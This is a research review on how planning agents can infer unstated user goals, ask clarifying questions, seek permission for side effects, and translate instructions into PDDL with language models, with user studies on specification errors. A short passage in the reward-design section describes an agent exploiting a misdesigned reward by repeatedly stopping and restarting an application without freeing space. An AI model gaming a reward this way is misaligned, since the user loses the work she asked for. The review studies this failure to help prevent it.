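A default of changing as little as possible treats every unmentioned fact alike, so an agent can't use it to learn that one user needs the application running or that another must destroy the report. The agent could instead treat the stated goal as evidence, infer what else the user may want, and ask her about whatever remains unclear. Mechergui and Sreedharan designed a method of this kind for classical planners. The user gives the agent her goal and a plan she believes would achieve it, and the plan contains much of the information missing from the goal.

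### What a suggested plan reveals

In their tea example, the user suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow her plan, but it can work out what result she expects by simulating the plan in the user's model. It computes the state that the plan would produce if her beliefs were true. In that state the tea is ready, the leaves are good ones, and the robot has used the ladder.

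Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that this expected state, S, contains everything the user wants, whether or not she mentioned it. Her intended goal G* then lies between two sets that the agent knows:

> G^H ⊆ G* ⊆ S,

where G^H is the stated goal. If the agent can make all of S true, it doesn't need to know which of those facts she cares about, because a plan that achieves S also achieves every part of it. The plan need not resemble hers. In related research on "explicable planning", the agent tries to behave as the user expects, but here only the outcome has to match.

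The user may also describe how she would do the job herself. The agent then simulates the plan using her model of her own abilities instead of her model of the agent. Many people would probably find it easier to plan for themselves than for a machine they don't know well.

### Choosing the questions

The agent asks questions only if it can achieve the stated goal but not the whole expected state. It first estimates how likely the user is to want each unstated fact f, using the length of her plan. If she suggested more actions than the stated goal requires, she probably had a reason, and f may be that reason. The formula is

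> p(f ∈ G*) ∝ e^(−β · |C(π^H) − C(π_f)|).

C counts the actions in a plan, π^H is the plan she suggested, and π_f is the shortest plan in her model that achieves the stated goal and f together. The closer the two plans are in length, the more probable f is. The parameter β sets how strongly the agent expects people to suggest efficient plans. In the tea example, the detour with the ladder makes sense if she wants good leaves, but also if she wants to see the ladder used, so both facts get a high probability.

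The agent then estimates how useful it would be to ask about f:

> value(f) = p(f ∈ G*) · V(f ∈ G*) + (1 − p(f ∈ G*)) · V(f ∉ G*).

V is the probability that the agent will know, after hearing that answer, whether it can satisfy the user. To calculate V exactly, the agent would have to test every set of facts she might intend, so Mechergui and Sreedharan use a quick approximation based on the facts that the agent can't achieve together. This approximation never ranks a fact involved in the conflict below one that isn't.

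The whole procedure has five steps:

1. If no plan achieves the stated goal, report that no plan exists.
2. If some plan achieves the whole expected state, return it without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, ask about the unstated facts in the expected state one at a time, in order of value.
4. After a "yes", add the fact to the goal. If no plan achieves the enlarged goal, report that no plan exists.
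5. After a "no", drop the fact. If some plan achieves the goal, the confirmed facts and everything not yet asked about, return it.

Questioning therefore stops early if the user wants a fact that the agent can't achieve, if she wants several facts that it can't achieve together, or if the agent finds a plan that covers everything she could still want. Otherwise, the agent asks about every unstated fact in the expected state and plans for the ones she confirms. The procedure always finds an acceptable plan if there is one.

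In the tea example, using the ladder is the only expected fact the robot can't achieve. Once the user says she doesn't care about the ladder, the robot can plan for everything else. Mechergui and Sreedharan report an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, with a maximum of 8. A single question about the ladder would have been enough, so in at least half the runs the program must have asked about something else first. They don't explain why.

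### The report and the application

Suppose the user in the disk example states the goal {space-free} and suggests plan C, which stops the application, clears the cache and restarts the application. She believes the agent frees space only by clearing caches. In her model, plan C ends in {space-free, report-present, app-running}.

If the agent can carry out plan C, it doesn't ask the user anything. It has to achieve the whole expected state, so it can't return plan A, even though its own model includes delete-report and A is shorter. The user has protected the report without thinking it was in danger. She has also shown that she can accept losing the cache, since her plan clears it.

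Now suppose the agent has no permission to start applications. It can keep the report by using plan D or keep the application running by using plan A, but it can't do both, so it has to ask. Mechergui and Sreedharan set β to 1 in their experiments, and with that value the weights are as follows:

- For app-running, the shortest plan in the user's model is C itself. It has as many actions as her suggestion, so the weight is e⁰ = 1.
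- For report-present, the shortest plan in her model is D, which has one action fewer, so the weight is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

She included a step to restart the application, so the agent infers that she probably cares about it. The agent still asks about the report first, because a "no" to either question would leave a plan that covers everything else, and by these weights she is more likely to say "no" to the one about the report.

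| Does the report have to survive? | Does the application have to be running? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | not asked | plan A |
| yes | no | plan D |
| yes | yes | no plan exists |

The report's low weight doesn't mean that the user cares little about it. In her model no plan can lose the report, so keeping it never makes a plan longer. Every fact she considers unavoidable gets the same low weight for this reason, however much it matters to her, and these are the facts she is most likely to leave out of her goal. In this procedure the weights affect only the order of the questions, so the report stays protected until she says otherwise. Skipping low-weight facts to save time would remove that protection.

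The procedure also treats each "yes" as a hard constraint and cannot record that one fact matters more than another. In the last row of the table, a user who says "yes" twice therefore gets no free space, although she might well prefer plan D to a full disk. The agent could at least explain the conflict and let her choose what to give up, as in research on minimal correction sets.

### The experiment

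Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the procedure on the 25 competition problems from which they had deleted one goal fact at random. They gave the simulated user false beliefs by randomly removing preconditions and delete effects from the agent's actions, so she could only underestimate what the actions require and how many facts they make false. They ran the procedure ten times on each problem, and the simulated user always answered correctly.

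| Domain | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in the other problems | Unstated facts in the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 2.6 to 7.3 | 3 to 8 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 | 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 6.7 and 14.0 | 24 and 25 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 9.8 to 10.8 | 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 | 55 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the agent didn't need to ask any questions because it could achieve everything the user expected, so it finished at the second step. This is the most encouraging result, but the probability formula did not contribute to it.

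The other 12 problems needed about 10 questions on average, or 63% of the number needed to ask about every unstated fact. In Blocksworld the figure was 90%, so the ordering saved very few questions. Computing time was not an obstacle, since the slowest problem took about 35 seconds on average, but having to answer 29 questions about one request would be more of an obstacle for a person.

No people took part in the experiment. The program also had the user's exact model, including her mistakes, which a real agent would have to find out. The experiment therefore measured how many questions the procedure needs when it has the right model and gets the right answers. It didn't test whether people can suggest useful plans or answer such questions reliably.

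### When the user writes a reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, extended the idea to agents that maximise a reward. They assume that the user expects the agent to visit some states and avoid others. She then writes a reward that, in her model of the agent, leads to behaviour that meets those expectations. The reward is misspecified if, in the agent's model, at least one way of maximising it violates an expectation.

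They argue that there may be no "true" reward for the agent to discover. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed them up. Any reward that leads to the safe state in her model leads to the unsafe state in reality, and she would regard any reward that works in reality as a mistake. Her expectation that the agent ends up safe is the same in both models, so they conclude that the agent should try to recover that expectation.

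This example depends on its definition of rewards. A reward belongs to an action taken in a state, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so it can earn a reward only by pressing a switch. A reward for being in the safe state would lead to the correct switch in both models, and so would a plain goal like {safe}. The argument is therefore stronger for rewards that specify how to do a task than for those that describe its outcome. People do write the first kind, and Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people encode solution strategies in their rewards.

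To recover the expectations, the agent looks at all the ways of maximising the reward in the user's model. She believes that every one of them is acceptable, which gives two limits:

- A state that she wants the agent to avoid can't appear in any of them.
- A state that she wants it to visit has to appear in all of them.

The agent collects the states that meet each condition and searches its own model for behaviour that avoids every state in the first group and visits every state in the second. If it finds none, it asks about the states that rule such behaviour out, with questions like "do I need to avoid this state?"

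On five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells, the agent asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average. A simplified version of inverse reward design, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence about a true one, served as the comparison. It asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, whereas the new method is guaranteed to violate none. That guarantee depends on two conditions, which also held in the earlier experiment. The program was given the user's model, and it took its answers from the correct solution.

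### States that a user thinks unavoidable

Tulli and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows exactly what the user believes. Their agent starts with a set of possible user models and doesn't need a suggested plan. In each model, it finds the bottleneck states, which every route to the goal passes through. It then combines the states from all the models into one list of things the user may want.

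The agent then works out which combinations of these candidates it can achieve and computes a questioning strategy with the lowest expected number of questions. The strategy starts with the bottlenecks that the agent can't reach at all, an order that Tulli and colleagues prove is optimal. If the user wants one of these states, no acceptable plan exists and the questioning ends. Otherwise, the agent has eliminated a candidate it would have had to ask about anyway. For the remaining candidates, the strategy treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely, so it doesn't use evidence about what people tend to want.

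They tested the strategy in four grid environments against an agent that asked about every candidate:

| Grid | Questions when asking about everything | Questions with the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 3.7 to 4.8 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| 6×6 | 3.7 to 7.7 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| 8×8 | 11.6 (3.2 in one environment) | 3.2 |

The strategy's advantage was greatest on the largest grids, where it cut the number of questions by about 72% in three of the four environments. However, preparation on those grids took more than five minutes. Each configuration was run only three times, and some of the differences on the 6×6 grids were not statistically significant.

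Tulli and colleagues point out that an agent with no idea what the user believes could consider every possible model. The method would still be correct, but it would lose most of its value, because almost every state is unavoidable in some conceivable model and would therefore become a candidate. The agent still needs a fairly good idea of how people see the task.

### Asking permission to change things

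An agent can also ask without any model of the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it may not, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission. This is stricter than the default in the previous section, because the agent may not change these features even temporarily.

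Asking about every unknown feature would be "unbearably tedious", so the agent first works out which ones could affect its choice. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and other routes require it to open a door and sometimes to move boxes. The search works like this:

1. The robot finds the best plan on the assumption that it may change everything. This plan dirties the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
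2. It finds the best plan that leaves the carpet clean. This plan opens a door and moves a box, so both of these are relevant too.
3. It continues with different combinations of forbidden changes until no new features appear.

One box and one door never appear, because no best plan would change them whatever the user allowed. The robot doesn't ask about them.

In the disk example, the search starts with plan A, which makes the report relevant. If the agent may not touch the report, the best plan is D, which makes the cache and the application relevant. If it also may not change one of those, no plan is left. The agent never asks about making a copy, because a shortest plan never includes one. A user who would have been happy with plan B therefore doesn't get the chance to say so.

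If the agent can interrupt the user only once and ask about only a few features, it has to choose among the relevant ones. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the agent considers each possible question and finds the permissions under which a different question would have led to the greatest improvement in the plan. It then asks the question for which this worst-case difference is smallest. The agent doesn't have to estimate how likely any permission is, but the search can be slow. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's grid-world tests, the method solved no problem within 30 minutes when every feature was unknown.

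It also assumes that the agent already has a safe plan and wants to find a better one. In the disk example the agent has none at the start, because every way of freeing space changes something the user hasn't mentioned. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020) describes how an agent in this situation can try to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average. If each answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", an agent that first asks "may I delete the report?" needs 1.75 questions on average, while one that first asks about the cache needs 2.25.

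### Several plans to choose from

The agent could also show the user several plans and let her pick one. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2012), in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, suggest this for users whose preferences the planner doesn't know. A larger set is more likely to contain a plan the user likes, but it takes longer to compute, and they doubt she could inspect all of it. So they look for a small set of plans that differ as much as possible.

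They measure the difference between two plans by comparing their actions, the states they pass through, or their causal links, which record how one action makes another possible. A simple action-based measure is the fraction of the plans' distinct actions that appear in only one plan. In the disk example, plans A and D have no actions in common, so their distance is 1. Plans C and D have three distinct actions between them and share two, so their distance is 1/3. If the planner may show two plans, it will choose one that deletes the report and one that clears the cache. The user will then notice that the report is at risk, even if she had never thought of it.

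With two plans, though, the planner has no basis for choosing C over D, because both are at distance 1 from A and B. A user who needs the application running may see only D. The measure gives starting an application the same weight as any other action. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) reports the reverse problem, in which an earlier technique sometimes returned plans that did the same thing with different actions.

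*Behaviour Planning* (2024) presents a toolkit for generating diverse plans, based on a framework that lets people define which features make two plans different. In the disk example, someone who listed "the report survives" and "the application is running" as features would get a useful choice of plans. But whoever writes the list has to know which facts matter, and the stated goal doesn't include that information.

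When the planner has some information about the user's preferences, it can use that information to choose plans. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a business traveller who cares more about the length of a flight than its price. She may not be able to say how much more, so the planner uses a probability distribution over the possible weights for length and price, and looks for a small set of plans that represents the best choices across that distribution.

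They prefer showing the user one set of plans to having her criticise one proposal after another, because each new plan can take a lot of computing. It is also less work for her, since she only has to choose. If she rejects all the plans, however, the planner gets little information about why unless it asks.

### Wrong models and wrong answers

The goal-alignment method depends on an accurate model of what the user believes. Suppose the agent has a tidy-up action that clears the cache and deletes the report, but the user thinks it only clears the cache and suggests it as her plan. If the agent simulates the plan in her model, the report survives, so the agent includes the report's existence among the facts she may want. If the agent mistakenly uses its own model, the report is gone at the end, so the agent concludes that she can't want it and deletes it without asking.

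Designers can reduce this risk by having the agent consider several user models, as Tulli and colleagues do, or by having it ask permission without relying on one. Both approaches tend to produce more questions. In research on preferences, Nguyen and colleagues criticise an earlier method for ignoring how hard its questions were to answer, and they contrast it with work by Craig Boutilier that takes the effort of answering future questions into account. Tulli and colleagues penalise questions so heavily that their agent never asks an extra one just to find a shorter route.

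Users also make mistakes in their answers, and a mistake becomes more likely as the number of questions grows. If a user has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, and her errors are independent, she has a 60% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake and a 23% chance of answering 29. Some mistakes are worse than others. The agent may delete the report if she wrongly says that it doesn't have to survive, while the opposite mistake may lead the agent to choose an awkward plan or refuse the task. A second confirmation just before an irreversible action would catch some of these errors, but it would add one more question.

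Even a user who answers every question correctly can't help with a fact that the agent's model leaves out. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022), an agent may dirty a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't include this effect. The paper proposes that the agent learn about such effects from user feedback, which can prevent it from dirtying the rug again but not necessarily from doing so the first time. In the disk example, the agent would learn about unsaved work after someone had lost some.

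The simulations don't show how often real users would cause these problems. Tulli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that user studies were one of their immediate next steps. They plan to give many participants realistic everyday tasks, possibly with a robot, and measure how much effort the questions require. They also want to find out whether people would accept more questions if the answers made the agent significantly more efficient.

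## Whether people can state the facts they want

Two of the four ways of closing the gap, careful authorship and a richer goal language, require a user who can write down what she means. The other two, preserving what she doesn't mention and inferring what she wants, are based on the assumption that she often can't. Research on incomplete planning goals has mostly used simulated users, but researchers in robotics and software verification have tested real people on related tasks, such as choosing goals for a robot, writing and reading temporal logic, and designing rewards.

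### Goals, steps and rules for a household robot

Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, asked 409 people to program a simulated robot in a house with four rooms. Only about a third had any programming experience. Each person attempted three of ten tasks, such as taking coffee to someone who might be in any room. They used one of four interfaces, assigned at random:

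- Sequential: a list of actions in order, with loops and conditions.
- If-then: rules that start an action when some event happens.
- Goal-only: conditions for the robot to make true, each with high, medium or low priority. The software works out the actions.
- Full: goals, plus the actions and features of the world that the software should consider.

Participants built their programs from blocks on a screen and could watch the robot run them before submitting. A program counted as correct only if it gave the expected result in every simulated trial.

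| Interface | Correct programs | Average length in blocks | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 72% | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| If-then | 68% | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Goal-only | 60% | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Full | 51% | 8.7 | 3.6 |

Ayalew and colleagues describe goal-only performance as similar to that of the sequential and if-then interfaces. Their tests support this for if-then rules, but sequential programs were correct significantly more often than goal-only ones. Goal-only programs were much shorter but took no less time to write. Two in five goal-only programs were wrong, although the people who wrote them were fairly confident in them.

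The paper also reports that goals worked better than if-then rules when there were many possible arrangements, such as when a toy could start in any room. But its *Supplementary Material* lists no significant difference on that task, so this advantage is doubtful.

### What the goal-writers got wrong

The *Supplementary Material* also sorts the errors. These are the most common ones among participants who submitted incorrect goal-only programs:

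| Error | Participants |
|---|---|
| Neglected a situation the robot could meet | 23 (46%) |
| Wrote each step of the task as a goal | 17 (34%) |
| Gave no clear order of priority | 15 (30%) |
| Misunderstood how the robot senses that it has finished | 10 (20%) |
| Misused "and" | 6 (12%) |

Of these errors, neglecting a situation is the closest to an underspecified goal. In one task, the robot had to take mail to the kitchen or coffee to the bedroom, depending on which appeared on the porch. Several participants programmed it to move only one, although the instructions named both. This error was about as common among incorrect sequential and if-then programs (48% and 45%), so it doesn't seem to come from stating goals in particular.

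The sensing errors show how a user can misread what a fact refers to. The robot senses only the room it is in and has no memory of the others, so the tutorial taught participants to express "the toy is in the playroom" as "I am in the playroom and a toy is in the room". If a user wanted the toys out of the kitchen but asked only for no toy in the room, the robot could satisfy the request by going into any room without toys. Ayalew and colleagues suggest giving the robot a memory and knowledge of the whole house, which would fix the domain model instead of requiring users to adapt to it.

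With the full interface, 49% of the participants who submitted incorrect programs had left out actions or features that the robot needed. Such an omission usually keeps the robot from finishing its task. Leaving report-present out of a goal is harder to notice, because the agent still finishes and reports success.

### Choosing facts and previewing the plan

Ayalew's participants wrote goals for a learning algorithm. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) presents Polaris, a tablet system that lets people set goals for a classical planner instead. Users draw a series of checkpoints and choose the facts that should be true at each one, and the planner, Fast Downward, fills in the actions. Users can also make the robot wait for a condition before it moves on.

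Checkpoints let a user add background knowledge without writing out every step. In Porfirio and colleagues' example, a caregiver wants a robot to deliver lunch to a resident. Under the rules, residents eat in their rooms, but this one is usually elsewhere at midday. The caregiver therefore adds an earlier checkpoint at which the robot has told the resident about lunch.

The experiment compared Polaris with and without a plan preview. Its 32 participants, all from the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, had ten minutes to specify a tidying job. The robot was supposed to bring them a dirty cup and plate, wait while they washed the dishes and put them on a drying rack, and then put the clean dishes in a cupboard. Some possible mistakes were omissions. For example, if a participant forgot to make the robot wait until a dish was on the rack, the robot looked for it on the countertop and stopped when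 it wasn't there.

Porfirio and colleagues scored each program by how many of four objectives it could achieve: a clean cup, a clean plate, the cup in the cupboard, and the plate in the cupboard. Only 14 of the 32 participants scored three or four, including eight of the 17 with the preview and six of the 15 without it.

The preview significantly improved one of three measures of plan quality, the number of actions a person would have to add to finish the whole job (p = 0.017, one-sided). A standard correction for testing three measures would put the threshold at about 0.0167, so this evidence is borderline.

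How people used the preview may matter more than whether they had it. Eight participants used it to check their work or fix mistakes, and they achieved an average of 3.6 of the four objectives. Four others never opened it or didn't explore the plan it showed, and they averaged 0.75. Two more relied on it heavily but couldn't correct their programs, and they averaged 0.5. Participants chose how to use the preview, and those who knew more about robots also tended to write better programs, so the preview may not have caused the difference. Porfirio and colleagues recommend that such tools show feedback automatically whenever the user changes a program.

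Polaris shows the robot's actions in order on a map, and the user can tap an action to see the state it produces. A short list of only the facts the plan changes would probably be easier to check, but the experiment didn't test that kind of preview.

### When the software fills in the rest

Interviews in the Polaris study suggested that some people find goals harder to think about than actions. *Understanding On-the-Fly End-User Robot Programming* (Stegner, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from 21 people who used Tabula, a tool that completes imprecise instructions. A user speaks a command and draws a path on a map. If she says "put the groceries in the kitchen" and draws a path from the garage to the kitchen, Tabula infers that the robot should first pick up the groceries and then put them in a cabinet. Eleven participants would have liked to give instructions step by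 step instead.

Participants disagreed about whether Tabula should make assumptions. Eleven spoke positively about its assumptions, often because they seemed natural or saved work. Thirteen spoke negatively, and four did both. One critic thought that assuming a cabinet made sense for groceries but would be wrong for a robot moving gravel around a yard. Another said they didn't know what the robot would assume. Only one of the seven participants who knew no programming language appreciated the assumptions, but seven people are too few to establish a pattern.

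These reactions create some difficulty for agents that infer unstated goals, because even a good guess may bother a user who can't tell what the agent guessed. Showing her the result helps. Stegner and colleagues found that participants relied on the list of program steps to understand the tool, and six wanted to redo or revise their programs after reading it. Two participants also wanted to tell the robot to avoid certain areas, so even users who disliked formal input had hard constraints in mind.

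### Leaving out "always"

A richer language lets a user write such constraints, but she has to write them correctly. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied mistakes in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two of them had attended a talk on using LTL in robot planning, where the speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

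The researchers collected questions and common wrong answers from 90 students, then tested three more groups. Participants translated short formulas into English, and English sentences into formulas. Most of these described a panel with red, green and blue lights.

| Participants | Errors from formula to English | Errors from English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
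| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was much harder than reading them, even for researchers who had used LTL before. The most common writing error, with 64 instances, was misusing "always". Participants usually left it out, though a few added it where it didn't belong.

Suppose a user in the disk example means `(always (report-present))` but writes only `report-present`. In LTL, a formula without a temporal operator describes the first state. The report exists at the start, so plan A satisfies her formula even though it deletes the report. The same mistake would be less serious in PDDL3, because a bare fact in the goal applies to the final state, which rules out plan A.

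Some students also wrote formulas as if variables would keep their values unless the formula changed them. LTL lets variables change unless a formula forbids it, so these formulas allowed changes that the students had implicitly ruled out. This is modest evidence that people expect unmentioned things to stay the same, and a planner that by default preserves whatever a goal doesn't mention would come closer to that expectation.

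The ambiguity of English also caused trouble. In the group of 57 students, 18 answers were correct for a reading that the researchers hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on now or later, or that it is off now and turns on later.

These error rates may not carry over to practice, because participants saw abstract questions without a real use for the formula and had no tool to test what it meant. Greenman and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to write plain final-state goals, so the study can't show how many errors the richer language adds. It does show that a language able to express "never remove the report" allows a mistake that a plain list of facts doesn't.

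### Checking whether a specification is safe

If an expert or a program writes the constraints, the user only has to confirm that they are adequate. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this. The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can describe numerical quantities and time intervals. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. This resembles Mechergui and Sreedharan's test for a misaligned goal, with the specification as the stated goal and winning as the intended one.

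Participants answered an average of 13.6 of 30 questions correctly (45%), even though they earned money for each correct answer. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would get 15 right on average. Participants did well on specifications that guaranteed a win but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed a loss.

Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one plan that wins. Someone checking {space-free} this way would picture plan C, see that it frees space safely, and approve the goal without considering plan A.

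Participants saw each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the logical symbols weren't the main obstacle. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher than the others, although the comparison is rough with so few of them. They were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers.

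Users therefore probably need more than a plain English translation to check a specification. Siu and colleagues propose showing example plans next to the rules, or letting people choose between several specifications instead of approving one. The examples would need to include bad plans, because a person who sees only plan C has even less reason to think of plan A.

### Experts designing rewards

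Reward design also requires people to choose numbers. A reward that exactly matches a task often gives 1 point for success and 0 otherwise. Agents can struggle to learn from such rare feedback, so designers usually replace it with a more informative reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts doing this in a controlled study that imitated how they usually work.

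The experts in the study tended to judge separately how good each action was in each state. But a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over a whole run, so rewards that look reasonable individually can add up to the wrong task. In the disk example, a designer might subtract 1 point for stopping the application and add 2 for restarting it, because both numbers fit her preferences. An agent could then gain a point each time it stopped and restarted the application, and keep doing so without freeing any space.

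Booth and colleagues also found that experts fitted their rewards to a particular algorithm and its settings. A reward can look correct because one algorithm happens to learn good behaviour from it, even if another may learn worse behaviour.

Trial and error seems to be common in reward design. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors described their process. All eight teams chose a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by hand until the learned behaviour seemed satisfactory.

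Small problems can be difficult too. In Hungry-Thirsty, a simple test environment, the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, but its performance depends only on how long it avoids hunger. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites Booth and colleagues as evidence that practitioners struggle with this environment. A designer who gives too many points for not being thirsty could get an agent that drinks but neglects to eat.

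These results only indirectly support Mechergui and Sreedharan's preference for goals over rewards. A plain goal has no reward to accumulate, so the agent gains nothing by restarting the application repeatedly. But the study didn't compare the two formats, so it's unclear whether the same experts would have listed the right facts.

### What the instructions had already settled

In most of these studies, the experimenter supplied the goal. Ayalew's participants read that the mail belonged in the kitchen, and Greenman's read a sentence to translate. The scores therefore measure how accurately people can encode or check a goal that somebody else has put into words, but not whether people notice what they leave out when they state their own goals.

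It's hard to know which task is easier. A person who overlooks a case in the instructions in front of her may well overlook one that nobody has mentioned. But she knows her own laptop better than a fictional house, and she has more reason to care about a report she wrote.

Two studies come closer to the missing measurement. Stegner and colleagues let participants invent their own scenario after three prescribed ones, but they studied how people used the tool and didn't compare the finished program with a separate record of what each person wanted. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards to produce the driving behaviour they preferred. There was no correct reward to compare with, so the researchers counted instances of seven kinds of unwanted behaviour, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. These counts can show that an expert's reward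 permits a collision, but they miss any problem outside the seven categories and can't show whether an expert forgot about stopping or didn't mind it.

### A study of what people leave unsaid

To measure omissions, researchers would need participants who already have something to lose. They could pay each person to spend an hour writing a short report on a virtual laptop, with an application open and a few other files to look after. The disk would then fill up, and the participant would ask an agent to free some space. The rest of the study could run as follows:

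1. Participants state the goal in one of three randomly assigned formats: their own words, facts chosen from a visible list, or the same list with the option of marking conditions as hard constraints or preferences.
2. Half of each group see everything the agent can do, including deleting files. The others see only a demonstration in which it clears a cache.
3. A planner finds several different plans that satisfy the stated goal. For requests in ordinary language, the researchers first translate only what the participant actually wrote.
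4. Participants see what each plan would change and accept or reject it, with a reason.

The main result would be the share of participants whose stated goal allows at least one plan they reject. This applies the formal test of misalignment to real people's wishes, to the extent that the plans shown are varied enough to expose any misalignment. About 100 people per group would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 60%.

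The second step tests the claim that people omit what they believe can't go wrong. If the claim is correct, people who have seen only the cache demonstration should omit the report more often than people who know that the agent can delete it.

A plan preview might also create the preference it is supposed to reveal. Someone who reads that an application will be off may object, even if she would never have noticed otherwise. The researchers could carry out a plan for a separate group without showing it first, keep a backup, and return the laptop. They would then record whether each participant noticed the change and whether she would give up part of her payment to reverse it. They could also ask an open-ended question about what else had gone wrong, which could bring up losses that the vocabulary doesn't cover, such as unsaved work.

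Comparing the formats would help evaluate the four views. If people who see the list of facts rarely state goals that allow a plan they reject, careful authorship is workable, at least for vocabularies short enough to read. If they still leave out the report but reject plan A as soon as they see it, the case for previews and specific questions becomes much stronger. If most rejected plans change something the participants never mentioned, and participants seldom object to plans that change little, a conservative default would prevent much of the damage without asking them anything.

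## Whether language models can supply the unstated facts

When a user types "free some disk space", a program has to turn her sentence into a goal, which is a set of facts. Researchers increasingly use language models for this step. Because these models are trained on a lot of text about laptops and documents, they might also add facts that the user took for granted.

### From a sentence to a plan

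The process has four stages:

1. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language.
2. A language model reads the instruction and the domain model, usually with a list of objects, and writes a goal in PDDL.
3. A classical planner finds a plan that achieves the goal.
4. The agent carries out the plan.

Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, gave an early reason to use language models for translating instructions into goals rather than for planning. In preliminary tests, GPT-3.5 produced no successful plans for most of their tasks, but it translated many of the same instructions into correct goals.

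For the disk example, the model could write either of these goals:

```
(:goal (space-free))
(:goal (and (space-free) (report-present)))
```

Both are valid PDDL and use only facts in the vocabulary, but the planner deletes the report when given the first and keeps it when given the second. The planner isn't given the user's sentence, so whether it deletes the report depends on what the language model writes.

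Researchers can judge the translation by comparing it with a reference goal written in advance, by comparing it with everything the speaker wanted, or by checking whether the model responds with a question when the instruction leaves something important unspecified. These measures can give different results. If the reference goal is {space-free}, a model that adds report-present fails the first comparison, although most users would welcome the addition.

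### Setting the table and cleaning the kitchen

Xie and colleagues tested variants of GPT-3.5 on stacking blocks and on a simulated household. Some instructions described the whole goal and others only part of it. For the household tasks, the researchers wrote rules for what an acceptable goal should contain. The loose score required the goal to contain the necessary facts, and the strict score also required it to contain no unnecessary ones.

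| Instruction | Attempts | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sliced apple on the plate (and similar) | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Set the table for two persons | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Put the ice-cream where it belongs | 20 | 80% | 75% |
| Prepare a meal | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Clean up the kitchen | 20 | 90% | 35% |

The table-setting goals included cups, plates and utensils that the instruction never mentioned, which is the study's best evidence that a language model can fill in what a speaker takes for granted. In the kitchen task, 11 of the 20 goals contained everything the researchers considered necessary, plus something they considered unnecessary. No user took part, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers' idea of a clean kitchen.

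In another task, the model had to put one book next to another without moving the second, and it succeeded 99% of the time. When the researchers removed that restriction from the instructions, the model wrote goals that moved both books to a new place. Xie and colleagues call this technically correct but possibly against the user's intentions. The model supplied what belongs on a dinner table, but not the expectation that a book stays where it is unless someone asks to move it.

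The model also tended to treat every instruction as sensible. When asked to put two oranges on the table in a problem that contained none, it invented them. When the researchers told it to ask a question if a goal was unachievable, it correctly pointed out the missing oranges but still accepted a request for a sliced plate.

### Goals in game testers' own words

Newer models do much better at translation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 90 goals for testing video games and for standard planning problems. Accuracy ranged from 92% for GPT-4.1 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a difference of only about three goals.

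The 90 goals covered eight domains, four from planning competitions and four modelled on video games. Employees of the researchers' company wrote them in their own words. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL and couldn't see the domain models. Half of the goals, such as "restore the player's health to maximum", could be expressed in the given domain, and the rest, such as "jump ten times", could not.

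For expressible goals, a program accepted any answer identical to a reference goal, and a PDDL expert judged the other answers. For inexpressible goals, an answer was correct if it identified the goal as inexpressible, and nobody checked the explanation.

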